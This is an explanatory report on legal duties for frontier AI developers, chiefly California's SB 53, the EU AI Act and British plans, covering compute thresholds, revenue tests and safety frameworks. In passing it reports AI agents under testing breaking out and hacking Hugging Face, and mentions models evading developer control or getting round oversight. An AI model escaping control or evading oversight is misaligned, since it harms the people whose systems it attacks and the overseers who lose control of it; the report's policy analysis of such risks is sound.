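# Legal duties on frontier AI developers, and how to make them binding without heavy compliance costs

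## What frontier AI duties are and where they are law

Frontier AI duties are legal obligations on the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They deal with severe harm, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out an unsupervised cyberattack, or evading its developer's control. The European Union legislated first, in 2024, and South Korea, California, New York and Illinois have followed. All three American laws require the developer to write down how it will assess and reduce catastrophic risk, publish that document, and tell the authorities about serious incidents.

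### From training run to release

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes foundation models as general-purpose technologies that take a great deal of data and computing power to produce and can then serve as the base for many applications. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models. Courts cannot easily apply a word like "capable", so the American state laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations on numbers (FLOP, for floating-point operations). A chip performing a quadrillion operations a second would need about 3,200 years to do that many, and 20,000 such chips at full speed would need about two months. The EU AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP, above which it presumes that a model poses "systemic risk".

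Developers build these models in stages. In pretraining, a neural network repeatedly predicts what comes next in an enormous body of text and other data. After each batch of predictions, software slightly adjusts the network's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its output, to improve its predictions. The resulting model contains a great deal of information but follows instructions poorly, so developers train it further. They fine-tune it on examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system grades the model's attempts at tasks and software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The operations used in this later training also count towards the American threshold.

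Staff then often use the model inside the company, to write code or run experiments, before any customer sees it. Release comes last and takes two forms. A developer can offer access through an app or a programming interface while keeping the weights on servers it controls, so it can still patch or withdraw the model. Or it can publish the weights, which lets anyone download and alter them.

### Why the law binds the developer

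Ordinary law already applies to the user. A person who breaks into a bank's computers commits the same crime whether or not an AI model helped. The main argument for also placing duties on the company that trained the model is that it can do something about the danger. The developer chooses the training data, sees the model before anyone else and can change it, and a change to the model carries through to every product built on it. A hospital that buys such a product has no practical way to examine how the model came to behave as it does.

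There may also be no user to hold responsible. Miller's *Cyber security* recounts that in the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No customer had asked them to. Published weights raise a related problem, because the developer can no longer take the model back by the time a user does harm with it. British MPs heard evidence of this in 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

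Critics answer that risk depends on how a model is used. The same model can draft wedding speeches and help run a power station, and they argue that only the second use needs regulating. This seems right for many harms. Whether a hiring tool discriminates depends heavily on how an employer sets it up, and the EU AI Act has separate rules for such high-risk uses. The objection is weaker for theft of the weights or a model's escape during testing, since both can happen before anyone outside the company has used the model. California's law also partly accommodates the objection. It does not count a risk as catastrophic if the risk comes from information already available elsewhere in much the same form, or from combining the model with other software when the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

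### Four ways to write a duty

Legislators have four ways to require a company to be careful, and most of the argument over frontier AI law is about which to choose.

Legal duties can prescribe the method. A building code, for example, may require a handrail of a certain height on every staircase, which an inspector can check with a tape measure. The drawback is that such a rule locks in the technique in use when it was written. In frontier AI, the clearest attempt was the "kill switch" in SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contained this duty.

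A rule can prescribe a result. An exhaust-emission limit, for example, caps how much a car may pollute and leaves the engineering to the carmaker. Such a rule needs a reliable way to measure the result, and nobody has one for frontier AI. Bommasani and colleagues note the lack of a rigorous science of AI evaluation. A regulator also can't count disasters and adjust the limit, as it might with road deaths, when the law exists to prevent the first disaster.

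A third approach is to require the firm to manage its own risk. Under food-hygiene rules, a restaurant owner works out where food could spoil or become contaminated in their kitchen, writes down the controls, and follows them. Inspectors check that the plan exists and that staff keep to it. Lawyers call this management-based regulation, and its counterpart in AI is the safety framework.

Legislators can instead require disclosure. A biscuit manufacturer, for example, may use as much sugar as it likes if the label states the amount, and the pressure to use less comes from shoppers. The transparency report that a frontier developer publishes when it releases a model works on the same principle.

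California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing risk. The framework must cover a fixed list of subjects, including how the developer sets danger thresholds, what mitigations it applies, how it secures unreleased weights and how it manages risk from its own internal use of the model. The law leaves the content of each entry to the developer. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the analysis available to legislators in September 2025, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures.

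A developer can comply with the law by setting itself undemanding rules and following them. Evidence given to British MPs suggests that this is a real concern. Companies told the MPs that they would never release an unsafe model, yet they apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. The duty to comply does make a developer's published commitments enforceable, and a separate provision forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether the developer is keeping them. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

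The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. This is a good argument against writing technical methods into statute, but it is weaker evidence that a company's own framework will be strict enough. That depends on whether officials, customers or competitors react to a weak framework.

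### What makes a law lightweight

People may call a frontier AI law lightweight because it covers few firms, sets few requirements, requires no approval before release, or involves paperwork that costs little. SB 53 is lightweight in all four ways.

The law's full duties apply only to developers that pass the computing threshold and whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A smaller frontier developer publishes a much shorter transparency report that gives its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, languages and types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Developers must publish their report before or when they release a model, but they don't need official approval to release it. In 2023, by contrast, OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful models, according to CSIS.

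A company can put the required information in the system card it would publish anyway. It may black out trade secrets and security details if it describes and justifies the redactions and keeps the full text for five years. The incident report form has four items: the date, why the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use.

A law can be light on one of these counts and heavy on another. Illinois SB 315 is structured like California's statute, but CSIS reports that it requires evaluation by an outside party, while California only requires a developer to disclose whether it used one. The EU AI Act covers more models and a broader range of harms than any American state law. A lightweight law is still binding, whereas the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that leading companies signed at Seoul in May 2024 contain several of the same measures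 but are voluntary.

### The veto of SB 1047 and the California Report

The British government was the first to announce duties of this kind and then not enact them. In February 2024, in its response to a consultation on AI regulation, Rishi Sunak's government set out a case for future binding requirements on developers of highly capable general-purpose AI. It declined to legislate yet, saying it first needed to understand the risks better. After the election that July, the new Labour government said in the King's Speech that it would seek legislation placing requirements on those developing the most powerful models.

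California moved faster, and in 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener. The bill's duties would have begun before training and would also have applied to auditors and to companies that rent out computing power. Industry strongly opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

In his veto message, Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that safety protocols and consequences for bad actors belonged in law. But he argued that a bill aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also faulted the bill for applying stringent standards to even the basic functions of a large model, while ignoring whether anyone was using a system in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions.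 He wanted rules based on evidence about how the technology was developing.

He asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, to supply that evidence. Their working group published a draft in March 2025 and the final California Report on 17 June. The report offers eight principles, which Bommasani and colleagues describe as "rooted in an ethos of 'trust but verify'". It takes no position on any particular bill.

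Trust here means relying on the companies' expertise and having them publish what they do. The group found "systemic opacity" in the industry about matters such as data acquisition, safety practices and testing before release, so publication would itself be a gain. Verification means having sources of information that the company does not control. Bommasani and colleagues name outside evaluators, with legal protection for their work, and employees who can raise an alarm without losing their jobs. They also recommend a system for reporting harm after release, because even perfectly designed policies will not prevent every bad outcome. Since the science of AI is immature, they would let lawmakers act on modelling, simulation and historical comparison as well as on harm that has already occurred. That answers a common argument for waiting, though people could still disagree widely about how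 good a simulation has to be before a legislature relies on it.

Wiener also wrote SB 53, which was meant to put these principles into law. The Senate had passed it 37 to 0, and Anthropic supported it, while two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, remained opposed. Legislators narrowed the bill considerably before Newsom signed it in September 2025. The new law does little to address his main objection to SB 1047. It still selects models by computing power, then by revenue, so it still doesn't cover a small but dangerous model. Bommasani and colleagues had defended thresholds as imperfect but often necessary, provided that lawmakers can revise them. The larger change from SB 1047 was in how much the law requires of developers above the thresholds.

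*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie report with Scott Singer as lead writer, presents SB 53 as a way out of an "evidence dilemma". Legislators may entrench bad policy if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait, so a first law should produce the information on which to base the next. The account comes from people close to the law: Singer was also a lead writer of the California Report, and several contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives the incident reports. *Trust but Verify* is also a little generous about how much SB 53 does to verify developers' claims. The law protects whistleblowers and requires incident reports, but it lets developers choose whether to have the outside evaluation that the California Report recommended.

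The model still spread to other states. New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. Illinois approved SB 315 in 2026. CSIS observes that the most demanding state bills failed, while the modest ones, which mirror what companies already do, became law. This pattern could reflect a sensible consensus or the extent of the companies' influence, and CSIS gives some support to both readings.

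### What became of the British commitment

Britain still has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which the House of Commons published on 18 November. The AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, tests models by agreement with their developers, and the committee rates its work highly. But AISI is not a regulator, and voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that it will see a model before release, that it will learn of an incident, or that anyone will act when its assessment differs from the developer's.

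The MPs call for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a separate regulator with power to pause high-risk training and prohibit deployment. These measures would go well beyond SB 53. They would also have to work on companies based abroad because, as the committee points out, American and Chinese firms develop most of the advanced models.

Ministers have neither ruled out legislation nor committed to it. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in October 2026 that "We will legislate wherever necessary", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. In the same article, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, replied that his announcement contained no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs on 30 November that AI was approaching a "dangerous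 tipping point". According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he has asked the companies to be transparent and responsible and wants an international "Manchester Compact" from Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

The nearest thing to a statutory duty is a clause on AI agents in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly covers operators of essential services such as energy and health. Accounts of the clause's reach differ. Miller describes a power to gather information when an agent escapes oversight or control and causes an incident, and reports that the minister could not immediately give MPs an example of what it would cover. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause as giving broad discretion to inspect developers anywhere in the world, require them to test their models, and sanction them if they refuse.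 Both are opinion pieces, and Miller's company monitors AI agents. According to Smith, the bill would cover a developer as a critical supplier to an essential service. That is a much less direct route than the one Britain announced in 2024. On 1 December, ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* still called the bill "upcoming".

### The regimes in December 2026

| Regime | Standing | Dates |
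|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2025; enforcement powers over them since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | In force | Signed September 2025; in force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted, not yet in force | Signed December 2025; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | Approved in 2026 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force | Since 22 January 2026 |
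| Australian proposal | Proposed only | None |
| US federal bills | Proposed only | FRONTIER Act introduced 23 July 2026 |

CSIS compared nine frameworks, including the European code of practice and the state bills, and found that all of them call for developers to write a safety framework, publish it, assess the model's risks, and mitigate those risks. Nearly all also require developers to protect the model against theft or unauthorised access.

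Congress had yet to pass a comprehensive AI law as of 2 December (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The White House has asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The FRONTIER Act would cover only developers training models above the 10^26 threshold that the states use (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*). Its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without her Republican co-author (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The law firm Crowell & Moring sees bipartisan support for mandatory frameworks but is less sure about timing, with Democrats about to control Congress and a Republican in the White House (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

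## Which developers and models are covered

A company needs to know whether a frontier AI law applies to it before it starts an expensive training run, when nobody can yet say how dangerous the finished model will be. Legislators therefore rely on stand-ins for danger that are easier to measure. The most common is training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model. California adds a revenue test, and the EU also lets officials designate a model based on its capabilities. Some scholars would rather regulate any company that spends enough on AI, regardless of the characteristics of its models.

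### Training compute

For several years, compute was a good guide to capability. Developers improved their models mainly by scaling up pretraining, as *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains. This took scarce chips and a lot of energy, so regulators could track who was doing it. Researchers had also found "scaling laws" that roughly predicted a model's capability from the size of its training run, which governments could use to prepare for the next model before it was built.

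*SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 operations in total. A foundation model learns from a broad data set, produces general output and can adapt to a wide range of tasks, so a model that only designs proteins would probably fall outside the law however much compute its developer used. Both integer and floating-point operations count, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by changing the number format its chips use.

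The EU's threshold is lower than California's and less rigid. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but it may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model to be equally capable, based on factors such as its size, benchmark results and number of users. California's SB 53 applies its threshold regardless of capability, so it would cover a mediocre model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations but not the best model in the world if that model was trained with 9 × 10^25.

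Developers and outsiders can estimate the compute in a training run with a simple approximation:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and fragments of words that a model processes. Predicting a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula counts only the active parameters for these models.

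Training a model with a trillion (10^12) active parameters takes about 6 × 10^12 operations per token, so it reaches 10^26 operations after about 16.7 trillion tokens. A model with 49 billion active parameters would need about 340 trillion tokens to reach 10^26, but only 34 trillion to reach 10^25. If its developer trained this smaller model on 50 trillion tokens, the EU would presume systemic risk, but the American state laws would not apply to it.

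The formula is a good guide only to pretraining. It leaves out the work of relating the tokens in a document to one another, which grows with the document's length. It also needs adjusting for reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many attempts at a task and the developer trains it on some or all of them. Generating an attempt takes about two operations per parameter per token, and training on it takes six more. If the trillion-parameter model generated five trillion tokens of attempts and its developer trained it on all of them, this would add 4 × 10^25 operations, or 40 percent of the American threshold. The formula also excludes any compute that other models used to write or filter the training data, and all compute used once customers start using the model.

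### What counts under SB 53, and for whom

SB 53's compute total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any "other material modifications" by the developer. A model that finishes pretraining at 8 × 10^25 operations is not yet a frontier model, but it becomes one if its developer uses another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it begins training a model that it intends to take past the threshold.

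The statute doesn't fully settle what counts as training compute. Developers increasingly use synthetic data, meaning text written by another model, and Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether the compute that produced it should count. They also point out that training runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, so a regulator has to decide whether to count the lost work. If future models keep learning after release, it may be hard to say when training ends. Two states with identical thresholds could answer these questions differently and so disagree about whether the same model is a frontier model. Companies would also have a reason to choose whichever counting method kept them below the threshold. This is a problem for models near the threshold, but a flagship model that used several times 10^26 operations is above it on any reasonable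 count.

Once a company is a frontier developer, its duties depend on which side of the $500 million revenue line it falls.

| Duty under SB 53 | Smaller frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
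| Refrain from retaliating against protected whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Run an anonymous internal reporting channel | No | Yes |

The Act's civil penalties apply only to large developers.

The revenue test combines the revenue of the developer and its affiliates, which the Act defines as anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under the same control. A conglomerate therefore can't avoid the heavier duties by putting its AI laboratory in a subsidiary that sells nothing. A laboratory owned by a supermarket chain with $10 billion in sales, for example, would be a large frontier developer from the start. An investor's revenue doesn't count unless the investor controls the company, so a start-up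 could take billions from a large technology company and stay in the lower tier. Because the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, a company that passes $500 million in March doesn't face the heavier duties until the following January.

While narrowing the bill, legislators raised the dollar threshold from $100 million and dropped provisions for foundation models below the compute threshold, according to the California Assembly committee's analysis. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes combining a model test with a company test as a way to reach the largest developers and the riskiest models without burdening smaller companies and less capable systems.

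### Companies that modify someone else's model

Many companies further train models that other developers have published. SB 53's definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", which suggests that these companies count only the computing power they use themselves. A company that fine-tunes a published frontier model would not become a frontier developer unless it used more than 10^26 operations itself.

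Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider in its own right if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For an original trained with 10^26 operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^25. If the original carries systemic risk, the modifier takes on the duties for models with systemic risk. If the company can neither find out nor estimate how much compute went into such a model, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations.

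Very few modifications are that large. Fine-tuning a trillion-parameter model on a billion tokens takes about 6 × 10^21 operations, less than a ten-thousandth of 10^26. This is good for a small business that adapts a model to answer questions about its products, but it also means that somebody could retrain a published model to remove its safeguards without crossing the threshold in either jurisdiction. For open-weight models, both regimes therefore depend on what the original developer did before publication. SB 53 covers publication because its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy. Similarly, the EU exempts some open-source models from part of its rules, but not those with systemic risk.

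### How many models the thresholds catch

SB 53 creates no register of frontier models, so outsiders have to estimate how many there are. According to the research group Epoch AI, about 30 publicly available models were above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025, and only two were above 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) uses these figures as the starting point for forecasting how the numbers will grow.

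Kumar and Manning began with the total compute available for AI. Training compute in Epoch's database had grown 6.3-fold a year, while a separate estimate based on chip production and efficiency was 3.4-fold. They gave the lower figure three times as much weight, for a central estimate of about 4.1-fold growth a year. They assumed that developers would use 40 percent of this compute to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028 as more went to research and running models.

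Finally, they divided the training compute among models of different sizes, using a pattern that held from 2017 to 2023, in which most compute went into the largest models. In 2023, for example, the largest model was Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and models at least a tenth of its size took 90 percent of the year's training compute. They simulated many futures with different growth rates and different degrees of concentration among developers, which produced a range for each threshold.

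| Threshold | April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

The same paper also tests a threshold that moves with the technology, covering any model whose training run is within a factor of ten of the largest so far. Its median forecast is that 14 to 16 new models a year would meet this threshold from 2025 to 2028, while the number of new models above a fixed threshold would rise every year.

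The forecast suggests that a higher fixed threshold mostly delays when frontier models cross it. Kumar and Manning report that the compute used for frontier models has been growing four- or fivefold a year. At that rate, the compute used for a typical frontier model grows tenfold in about a year and a half, and tenfold is the gap between the European and American thresholds.

These numbers only approximate what each law covers. The EU doesn't regulate models that are available only elsewhere, such as in China, and Kumar and Manning were unsure whether image and video generators would count as general-purpose. Both would make the true European figure lower. On the other hand, Epoch's database lists only notable models, and the forecast leaves out companies that become providers by modifying a model. The forecast also relies on a pattern from the years before developers began to rely heavily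 on reinforcement learning and longer "thinking" time, so it may be a poor guide to how they will divide their compute in 2028.

There are far fewer companies than models. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms build frontier systems. A company with ten frontier models needs a transparency report for each but only one safety framework, so a rise from two models to 81 would not mean forty times as much regulation. California's revenue test would also keep newcomers with modest sales out of the upper tier.

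### What a compute test misses

Engineers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a comment from a legal research institute, warns that these gains can make a fixed threshold obsolete. A model that needed 10^26 operations might have an equally capable successor that needs a third as many. Cheaper chips and heavier investment also push more models over the threshold, which the law firm Orrick calls "scope creep" in *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A fixed threshold can therefore be too broad and too narrow at once. Raising it would exempt some unremarkable models, but also more of the capable ones.

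A late amendment to SB 1047 tried to account for falling compute prices by limiting the bill to models that cost at least $100 million in compute to train. As chips become cheaper, $100 million buys more operations, so the amount of compute needed to reach the threshold rises automatically. A cost threshold doesn't help cover efficient models, though, because they use little compute and so are cheap to train.

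Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one's output, widens the gap. The small model can gain much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the compute. SB 53 counts the original training run and the developer's later modifications, but it doesn't mention the compute used to train the large model. Suppose a developer uses a model trained with 10^26 operations to produce training data for a new model with 49 billion active parameters, and trains the new model on 20 trillion tokens. By the formula, the new model's own training takes about 6 × 10^24 operations. That is below both thresholds, although the EU could still designate the model.

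Ball and Ramakrishnan think recent history has weakened the case for compute thresholds. In September 2024, shortly before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, many people expected OpenAI's next frontier model to be a much larger version of its predecessor. OpenAI instead released o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The far smaller o1-mini, released alongside it, could beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in those subjects.

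These models also improve when they spend more time reasoning, so a small model given a lot of time can match a much bigger one. This reasoning uses inference compute, the computing power used to run a finished model, which neither California nor the EU includes in its total.

SB 53 partly addresses the point about reinforcement learning, because it counts the compute used in that stage toward the total. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite industry estimates from 2025 that training after pretraining took 10 to 20 percent of the compute budget, and many observers expected the share to rise. The more compute developers use for this training, the sooner their models reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. But counting it doesn't help if reinforcement learning yields large gains from little compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that many people in the industry expected developers to increasingly use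 powerful methods that need much less compute than pretraining.

Most of SB 53's duties concern frontier models, even when a large developer also makes smaller ones. The developer must have a safety framework that covers its frontier models and publish a transparency report when it releases one, but it could release a capable small model without covering it in the framework or publishing a report. The whistleblower provisions are broader, protecting certain employees who report catastrophic risks from any of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those below the frontier threshold.

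The revenue test also has a gap, because a start-up with billions of dollars from investors and no customers can afford to train a frontier model but would owe California only the lighter duties. In SB 53's findings, the Legislature wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

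### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest regulating companies whose annual spending on AI research and development, or on compute, exceeds a set amount. The rules would cover the whole company, including its small models, its distilled models and any techniques it invents later. They compare this to financial services and insurance, where American regulators supervise firms because the risky products change quickly.

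The approach also suits risks that don't come from any one model. A spy might steal the secret of a powerful new training method from a developer, or an employee might sabotage the developer's internal safety systems. A law that regulates the company can require it to manage these dangers, which are hard to cover in a law that regulates models. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't say how strict the duties should be, and they accept that some rules would still refer to the properties of models.

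By contrast, the California Report cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's properties, such as its number of employees, because they "may inadvertently ignore key players", according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). It said that training compute might be the most attractive option. The warning is sound for headcount, since a few hundred people can build a frontier model, but weaker for spending, because frontier systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce. A spending test would cover a well-funded start-up with no sales, which California's revenue test puts in the lower tier.

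A spending test has other drawbacks. Companies would have to decide which salaries and chips count as AI research, and they could argue about this as easily as about synthetic data. It would also miss a small firm that built something dangerous cheaply. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal therefore deals well with small models from big companies but does little about small companies, so a legislature worried about both would need another rule as well.

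A proposed California ballot measure took a similar approach. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Fiscal Impact Estimate Report* (2026), the measure would create a state AI safety commission with authority over "frontier AI companies", defined by their scale and their substantial AI research and development in California.

Ball and Ramakrishnan explain why demonstrated capability is hard to use as the main trigger, although it would avoid stand-ins such as compute. Researchers disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. A model will probably acquire any such property during training, when its abilities are hardest to assess. A law that applied only after someone had demonstrated a danger would also come too late to gather early evidence about it. These objections are weaker against the EU's arrangement, in which compute brings in most covered models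 automatically and officials designate the rest.

### California's yearly review

Thresholds need updating, and Bommasani and colleagues advised lawmakers to be ready to change what a threshold measures as well as its number. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Under the final law, the California Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but only the Legislature can change them, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* points out.

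The department must take five factors into account:

- thresholds in international standards and federal law, with a duty to align with a federal definition where that is consistent with the Act's purposes
- input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government
- whether a company can tell before training or deployment that the law will apply to it
- how simple the test is to apply
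- whether outsiders can verify the result.

The last three favour numerical tests. A developer can calculate the compute for a planned training run in advance, but it can't know what the model will be able to do. Outsiders can roughly estimate compute from published details and look up a listed company's revenue. A private company's research budget is much harder to check, which counts against a spending test.

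The factors also count against the moving threshold that Kumar and Manning examined. It would keep the number of covered models steady, but a developer could not be sure whether its models were covered without knowing the size of its rivals' largest training runs. It would also release older models from the law when somebody else built a bigger one, even though the older models were no safer than before. A fixed number that the Legislature revises every year or two is cruder but easier to plan around.

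The Act tells the department to aim for models "at the frontier" and, in the upper tier, for "well-resourced" developers. None of the five factors directly concerns how well a definition matches how dangerous a model is. The review is therefore well suited to keeping ordinary companies out as computing gets cheaper, but less suited to bringing in a small, efficient model. Covering such a model may need the further legislation that the Act's findings mention. The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, also says in *California's AI law works by staying narrow* that the law's value depends on whether California keeps its definition of "frontier" up to date.

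The first review is due by 1 January 2027 and does not appear to have been published yet. The California Department of Technology took public comments until 1 June 2026, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. On 7 August, the page *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* in California Agency Reports, the state's register of official reports, still listed no filing.

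Another part of the state government has proposed going further. On 18 November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations that include state-written baseline standards for "all AI companies". The recommendations are not law, and the announcement doesn't define an AI company. If legislators took "all" literally, the standards would apply to thousands of businesses that have never trained a frontier model. If they meant all frontier developers, the change would mainly affect those with less than $500 million in revenue, which currently don't need a safety framework.

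## Writing, publishing and following a safety framework

AI companies wrote safety frameworks before any law required them. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic has published versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023. In SB 53's findings, the California Legislature recognised frameworks as an established industry practice, but found that some developers' reporting lacked the detail or consistency needed to protect the public. It therefore attached legal consequences to the frameworks.

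A large frontier developer in California must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its safety framework. It would break the law if it had excellent controls but never wrote them down, or if it published a framework but didn't follow it.

### The ten subjects

SB 53 lists ten subjects that the framework must cover. For each one, the right-hand column below gives an invented example of a commitment that an outsider could check. The law doesn't require these particular commitments.

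| What the framework must describe | A checkable commitment |
|---|---|
| How it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice | The company follows a named standard and lists every departure from it |
| Thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk | A model crosses the threshold if it helps novices complete a set share of a weapons-related task |
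| Mitigations applied once an assessment finds such a risk | Software screens every conversation about dangerous pathogens |
| Review of assessments and mitigations before release or extensive internal use | A named committee signs off in writing |
| Use of third parties to assess risks and mitigations | Two outside groups get four weeks with each new model |
| When to update the framework, and when a changed model needs new disclosures | Any doubling of a model's training compute triggers a review |
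| Security of unreleased weights against outsiders and staff | Two people must approve any copy |
| Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents | Engineers can cut off a model within an hour |
| Internal governance to make sure all this happens | A safety officer reports to the board every quarter |
| Risks from internal use, including a model getting round oversight | Staff investigate every alert about an agent within a day |

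The developer must describe how it "approaches" each subject, which is a fairly weak requirement. A company that never used outside evaluators could arguably satisfy the fifth entry by explaining that it relied on its own staff. The safety chapter of the European code of practice calls for a similar but more detailed document.

The framework also only has to cover catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it. A company can leave out discrimination, bad medical advice and most fraud without breaking this part of the law.

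### How a promise becomes a duty

Suppose a developer's framework says that outside biologists will test each new model for 200 hours before release, but the company falls behind schedule and stops the testing after 150. If the framework were only a voluntary pledge, the main consequence would probably be embarrassment. Under SB 53, the Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty because the company failed to comply with its own framework, and the state doesn't have to decide whether 200 hours was the right amount.

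The company can change its framework, though. It must review the framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate", so a review that changes nothing is lawful. It must publish and justify any "material" change within 30 days, but the Act doesn't define "material" or give officials power to reject a justification they find weak.

It is unclear which version of a framework binds a developer during the 30 days it has to publish a change. A developer could cut its testing requirement from 200 hours to 100 on 1 March, release a model on 10 March after 100 hours of testing, and publish the new framework on 31 March. The company would argue that it followed the rule in force at release. The Attorney General could reply that the duty is to follow a published framework, and the published version still required 200 hours on 10 March. The wording doesn't settle the question, but the Attorney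 General's reading seems better, since a company could otherwise excuse almost any breach by amending its framework afterwards.

Enforcement also depends on someone noticing the breach. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, and expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. A biologist sent home 50 hours early might well complain, but a missed internal review would be much harder to spot from outside, and California doesn't require an independent audit that might find it.

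### False statements

SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements applies beyond official documents, so it can cover a blog post or an executive's interview.

This gives some legal weight to promises that a company leaves out of its framework. OpenAI has written that it introduced monitoring of everything its Astra model does, including the reasoning it writes out, and a mandatory alignment evaluation before broader internal use. OpenAI would have to carry out these measures if it put them in its framework, but if it described them only in a post, it could drop them later as long as it stopped telling the public they were in place.

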